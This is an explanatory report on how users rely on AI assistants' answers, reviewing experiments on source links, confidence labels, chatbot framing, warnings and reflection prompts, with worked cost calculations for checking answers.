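Knowledge of the subject helps more when a person is sure of it. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the assistant's earlier record could not explain the result. When people were 50 percent confident in their first answer, true claims were only about 1 percentage point more persuasive than false ones. At 90 percent confidence the gap was about 17 points, mainly because people who were confident and correct were harder to talk out of their answers. But confidence was a poor guide to who was correct, since 45 percent of the answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

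Participants who rated their expertise in physics, logic or probability highly answered more questions correctly at first, but they were no better at resisting the assistant. People who said they enjoy thinking hard about problems resisted somewhat better. The participants were mostly students rating themselves, so the result is weak evidence about a pharmacist asking about drugs or a lawyer asking about case law.

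In Yazan and colleagues' sample, the more frequent chatbot users understood the technology better, which was associated with catching errors, but they also trusted chatbots more, which was associated with accepting errors. In the six-country survey, many people said they verified AI answers about health and politics through traditional sources. If they do, they are concentrating their checks on topics where mistakes do the most harm, which is sensible even for someone who can't tell which answers are wrong.

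### The cost of doubting right answers

Making everyone more suspicious would have the same drawback as the blanket warning in the first section, because people would also doubt right answers. Suppose a user accepts 90 percent of an assistant's right answers and 70 percent of its wrong ones, and the user's trust then falls by one standard deviation. If the multipliers in Yazan and colleagues' results reflect cause and effect, the odds of accepting a right answer would be divided by 1.7 and the odds of accepting a wrong one by 2.0, so the user would accept about 84 percent of right answers and 54 percent of wrong ones.

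Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the assistant's accuracy. The table is calculated for 1,000 answers, assuming that the user spends five minutes checking each answer they newly doubt and loses 20 minutes to each wrong answer they accept, as in the first section's example.

| Assistant's accuracy | Right answers newly doubted | Wrong answers newly doubted | Minutes spent checking | Minutes saved |
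|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29 | 81 | 550 | 1,620 |
| 90% | 53 | 16 | 345 | 320 |

The extra suspicion does about three times as much good as harm when the assistant is right half the time, as in the experiment. If the assistant is right 90 percent of the time, the suspicion does slightly more harm than good, even if every check finds the error. A user who discards the doubted answers without looking for better ones also loses 53 right answers to avoid 16 wrong ones. When users can't tell which of such an accurate assistant's answers are wrong, a five-minute check is worthwhile only if a mistake would waste more than 50 minutes.

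## Source links and confidence labels on AI answers

A provider can try to add cues that lead users to doubt an answer mainly when it is wrong. Many assistants already show links to sources, and researchers have also tried confidence ratings, warnings and different voices. A useful cue widens the gap between how often users accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, rather than only changing how much they trust answers on average.

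### A link that opens and a link that supports the claim

Librarians in telephone tests seldom named a source, while AI assistants often list several. But a linked page may not exist, may cover the topic without stating the claim, or may state the claim and be wrong. Users have to read the page to learn whether it supports the answer.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) graded 1,517 references that nine AI assistants gave in July 2025. Qwen's references scored second highest for the authority of the source but lowest for relevance to the question. A user who checked only for a reputable name in the link could easily have been misled.

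In the audits of Google's AI Overviews, the cited pages supported between 57 and 89 percent of claims. Suppose an assistant is right 90 percent of the time, and its linked pages support 85 percent of its right claims and 30 percent of its wrong ones. If every answer has a link, the link alone doesn't change the 90 percent chance that an answer is right. That chance rises to 96 percent if the user opens the page and finds the claim there, and falls to 66 percent if the claim is missing. By the first section's rule, the user should accept the answer if the page supports it and check elsewhere if it doesn't.

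### Trust without a click

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people asked a website their own questions and got ChatGPT's answers. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five, which were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, but relevant citations raised trust further. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

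Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10 percent, and just moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as a check. They had less trust in the answers they checked, but they may have checked those answers because they already doubted them.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults text from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as inflation and vaccines. Links raised trust in the text as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. Ding and colleagues' random links may have produced less trust than relevant ones because some of the addresses were visibly about another subject, whereas an invented link can look plausible. Both experiments measured trust, so they don't show whether links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

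People rarely click on source links in everyday use. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. On pages with an AI Overview, participants clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1 percent of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8 percent. On pages without an overview, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 percent of visits. Like Wikipedia's readers, many may have wanted only a quick fact. But when Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge whether answers were accurate, the click rate was still only about 12 percent with ChatGPT, whose references the students used most.

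### When links improve discrimination

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured reliance on right and wrong answers separately. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water, along with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often participants gave Theta's answer as their own.

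| Theta's answer came with | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Without links, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding links to a bare answer made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so links helped people tell the two apart. Explanations made people accept more of both.

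The improvement was modest, since people with links still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. If the same acceptance rates applied to an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time, links would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from about 89 to 91 percent. The researchers had also made sure that every link led to a real and relevant page, which assistants' links don't always do.

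The links mostly helped the people who opened them, but 189 of the 308 never did. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 19.5 percent of the time without links, 24.2 percent with links they didn't open and 37.0 percent with links they did. People who open links may be more careful in other ways, so opening them may not explain the whole difference.

Participants who opened a link spent about a minute longer on the question and were right 60 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for those who had links but didn't open them. If opening links caused that difference and a mistake wastes 20 minutes, the extra minute saved about two minutes on average.

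Some wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted themselves. For example, one response from Theta stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83 percent of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that assistants should highlight such contradictions, though they did not test this.

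### Evidence on the same screen

People may check AI answers more if they don't have to leave the page. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. Participants could open two documents of evidence in the same window, and they overwhelmingly named this evidence as the most useful information they had. In a trial run with no time limit, people often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict, so the researchers limited each decision to five minutes. But participants were asked to evaluate a fact-checking system, so they had more reason to read the evidence than someone asking a chatbot an everyday question.

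*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) gives better evidence on whether citations help people tell correct claims from incorrect ones. It tested a data-analysis chatbot whose citations open a window showing the steps and results behind a claim. Compared with no explanation, these citations led people to rate correct claims as more accurate in one experiment and incorrect claims as less accurate in another. Both changes are in the right direction, although rating a claim as accurate is not the same as relying on it. A chatbot can show its steps for a calculation, but it still has to rely on an outside source for a fact such as a historical date.

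### What a model's wording conveys

A weather forecaster can attach a percentage to a forecast. A language model also calculates probabilities for its possible answers, but assistants don't usually show them, so users have to infer the model's confidence from its wording.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the two. They showed people answers and explanations from three models and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. They measured discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

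| Model | Discrimination by the model's internal confidence | Discrimination by readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities helped identify which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of that information. Readers' confidence was also less well calibrated than the models'.

Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In one set of questions, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones. Across all three models, readers' discrimination, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence giving the answer and the model's confidence. This difference could be due to chance.

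Steyvers and colleagues then looked at what would happen if the wording of answers matched the model's internal confidence. They had prompted the models to begin answers with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and had shown these to people regardless of the model's real confidence. When they kept only the responses in which the wording matched that confidence, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved.

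However, the matched wording did not help participants choose more right answers. They knew little about the subjects, so learning that an answer was doubtful did not help them identify the correct alternative. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39 percent of the time. Someone who could look things up would gain more from the same wording.

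The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent right, so readers would probably be less overconfident about everyday answers. The models are also several generations old. Current ones know much more, but their wording may not reflect their confidence any better. Asking a model to state its confidence doesn't easily solve the problem either, because earlier research that Steyvers and colleagues cite found such statements less accurate than the model's internal probabilities.

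### High and low confidence labels

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied what they call factuality indicators, features that help users judge whether an answer is true. In May 2025 they surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. About 81 percent said they had received false or inaccurate answers in the past 30 days, including 27 percent who said this happened "rarely". These figures cover only errors that people noticed, so the 19 percent who said "never" may have received accurate answers or missed the mistakes.

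The researchers then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Half of the answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. The control group saw only the answer, and the others saw one of five designs:

- a small label reading high or low confidence
- the same rating in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85 or 30
- icons of the sources
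- source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach"

The designs made little difference to ratings of accuracy or trust, and often did no better than showing the answer alone. People who saw a high confidence label rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a low one. Accuracy ratings for right and wrong answers differed by almost exactly the same amount. The researchers had assigned the labels without regard to correctness, so an uninformative label affected accuracy ratings about as much as correctness did.

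After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. When the answer was wrong, trust fell further if the chatbot had expressed high confidence than if it had expressed low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious ratings may therefore be safer. Such ratings would protect the chatbot's reputation, but if it labelled nearly every answer "low confidence", the labels would not help users choose which answers to check.

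The experiment can't show how well accurate labels would work, but their potential value is easy to calculate. Suppose an assistant gets 800 of 1,000 answers right. It labels 700 answers "high confidence", of which 665 are right, and the other 300 "low confidence", of which 135 are right. As before, a check takes five minutes and a mistake wastes 20.

| What the user does | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to mistakes | Total |
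|---|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Checks everything | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Checks "low confidence" answers | 1,500 | 700 | 2,200 |
| Does the same, but the labels are random | 1,500 | 2,800 | 4,300 |

Accurate labels nearly halve the cost, while following random ones is worse than not checking at all.

Users also have to understand the labels. Of eight people the researchers interviewed, some took "85% confident" to mean an 85 percent chance of being right, and others that 85 percent of the answer was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, which would give users a reason not to check it themselves.

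### The same advice in a different voice

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, tested whether a chatbot's apparent identity affects how well people judge its advice. They showed 61 community health workers in rural India printed-style examples of chatbot conversations and asked whether they would follow the advice. One chatbot was neutral, one cited what most colleagues do, one told stories about a fellow health worker, and one spoke for the health department.

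The researchers define "calibrated trust" as the share of correct answers people follow minus the share of incorrect ones. This measures how well people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, not whether their average trust is at the right level. On routine questions, such as when to give a vaccine, the health workers followed 84.7 percent of correct answers and 58.7 percent of incorrect ones, a difference of 26 percentage points. Those figures combine all four chatbots, which produced very different results.

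| Chatbot's voice | Correct answers followed | Incorrect answers followed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 81.8% | 55.6% | 26 |
| What most colleagues do | 86.7% | 57.1% | 30 |
| A colleague's story | 75.0% | 90.0% | −15 |
| Health department | 90.5% | 9.1% | 81 |

In interviews, health workers said that a friendly colleague's story felt like confirmation, so they agreed without thinking. The health department chatbot's official voice made them slow down and compare the advice with their training. The pattern was similar on harder questions, such as what to do when a family opposes a hospital birth. On these questions, they followed all of the incorrect advice presented as a colleague's story and 7 percent of that from the chatbot.

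Each voice received only about 30 judgements on each type of question, and the 9.1 percent is one answer out of 11. The gap between the colleague and the health department is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact percentages are uncertain. The questions were also not perfectly balanced between the chatbots.

The official voice may not help people who lack training. One health worker said she caught a mistake because she already knew the right answer. Someone who doesn't know the answer might more readily accept false advice that appears to come from a health department. Hovland and Weiss found that students were more easily persuaded by sources they trusted.

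The health workers strongly preferred the chatbot with the colleague's stories, which won 53 of its 61 comparisons with the others. The health department's chatbot won 11. A developer who chose among them by user preference would have picked the one whose mistakes people were most likely to follow.

### Warnings, prompts and training

Li and Aral also tested a notice that Google displayed about the workings, advantages and drawbacks of AI search. On average it had no effect on trust, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. The notice was partly reassuring, because it said that high-quality web results significantly reduce errors. A blunter warning might have had a different effect.

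Marking the doubtful parts of an answer had more effect. Li and Aral coloured low-confidence text orange and, for some participants, high-confidence text green. Trust fell in both cases, though less when some text was green. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues in which highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. Wikipedia's warning tags can have a similar drawback.

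Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. *VArify* (2026) describes designs that delay the answer, ask for the user's judgement first or prompt the user to consider risks and alternatives. Wadhwa and colleagues cite evidence that prompts such as "are you sure?" reduce overreliance. But committing to an answer first is not enough. All of Jones and colleagues' participants did so, and many still adopted the assistant's wrong answer. *VArify* adds that such prompts encourage reflection but don't help the user find the error.

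Prompts also take time. A ten-second pause before each of 1,000 answers adds about 167 minutes. If the assistant is right 90 percent of the time, 100 of the answers are wrong, and catching one saves 15 minutes after subtracting the time spent checking. The pause makes up for the time it takes if it leads the user to check about 11 of the wrong answers. If it also leads the user to check 45 of the 900 right ones, the user must check about 26 wrong answers to make up for the lost time.

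The effect might also wear off. Kim, Ding, Warren, Wadhwa and their colleagues all tested people in a single short session, so their results don't show whether people would keep noticing a label or pausing at a prompt after months of use. Wadhwa and colleagues think the health department's voice might lose its effect once it becomes routine, or might gain authority with repetition.

Training might last longer because people can apply it to any assistant. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) describes a course that teaches students to check most where a tool is known to fail. This follows the logic of the first section's rule, but students need to know how often each tool fails at each kind of task. That information goes out of date quickly, as the improvement in Google's overviews showed. Teachers could test the course by giving trained and untrained students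 the same mix of right and wrong answers and comparing how many of each they accept.
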